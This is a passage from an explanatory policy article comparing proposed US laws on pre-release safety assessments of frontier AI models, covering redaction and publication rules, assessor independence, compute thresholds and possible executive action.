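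NIST's CRADA form doesn't require either side to publish anything, but the bill would require a developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report within 30 days. The developer could remove trade secrets and details of its "risk-prevention mechanisms", among other things, but would have to explain each kind of redaction. Breaking the rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

Suppose an assessor found that Tern's safeguards failed on 9% of dangerous questions. Tern might remove the figure, arguing that it revealed something about its risk-prevention mechanisms. Khan had criticised OpenAI's proposal for letting a company judge its own redactions, and recommended that a regulator receive the full text. The bill improves on the proposal in both respects. The assessor would send the full report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, and a new Under Secretary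 for AI Security would have 30 days to review any redaction that a federal or participating state attorney general considered too broad.

A journalist could not demand such a review, and the bill exempts the full reports from FOIA with no time limit. So the public would get more information promptly than under a CRADA, but would have less chance of getting the rest later.

Another weakness is that the developer chooses and pays the assessors, so they may not be independent. Khan suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. The bill does require assessors to avoid conflicts of interest, and Congress's auditors would report every year on the assessors' independence.

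The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that the same two representatives released in June. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would have written the institute into law and had it certify outside auditors. It would also have required developers to publish reports on their models' risks, but some in the industry objected to the audits and to sharing data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

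Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further in 2025 by proposing the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy before putting them on the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Developers that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day, and the programme would start within 90 days of enactment (LegisLetter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). Because the bill provides for classified testing, it would increase the government's access to models much more than the public's knowledge of them.

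Both the Senate bill and the FRONTIER Act cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Tech Policy Press's *Five questions the US government should answer* warns that this threshold can miss dangerous models, because better methods reduce the computing needed and cheap later training can add new abilities. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

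Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act was still before House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Even if Congress passed the act immediately, the first assessments might not be due for about 18 months, because the Commerce Department would first have to write rules and license assessors.

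### What could change without a new law

The institute could separate test development from pre-release testing now. It could keep using CRADAs to develop tests with companies such as Scale, where joint ownership and temporary secrecy make sense. For a test close to a release, it could sign a short agreement that sets dates for getting access, giving the developer its results and publishing a summary. The agreement should also state whether any office that sees the scores can delay the release.

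The White House could publish the unclassified parts of its framework. A developer would then know what it was agreeing to and what would happen if it refused.
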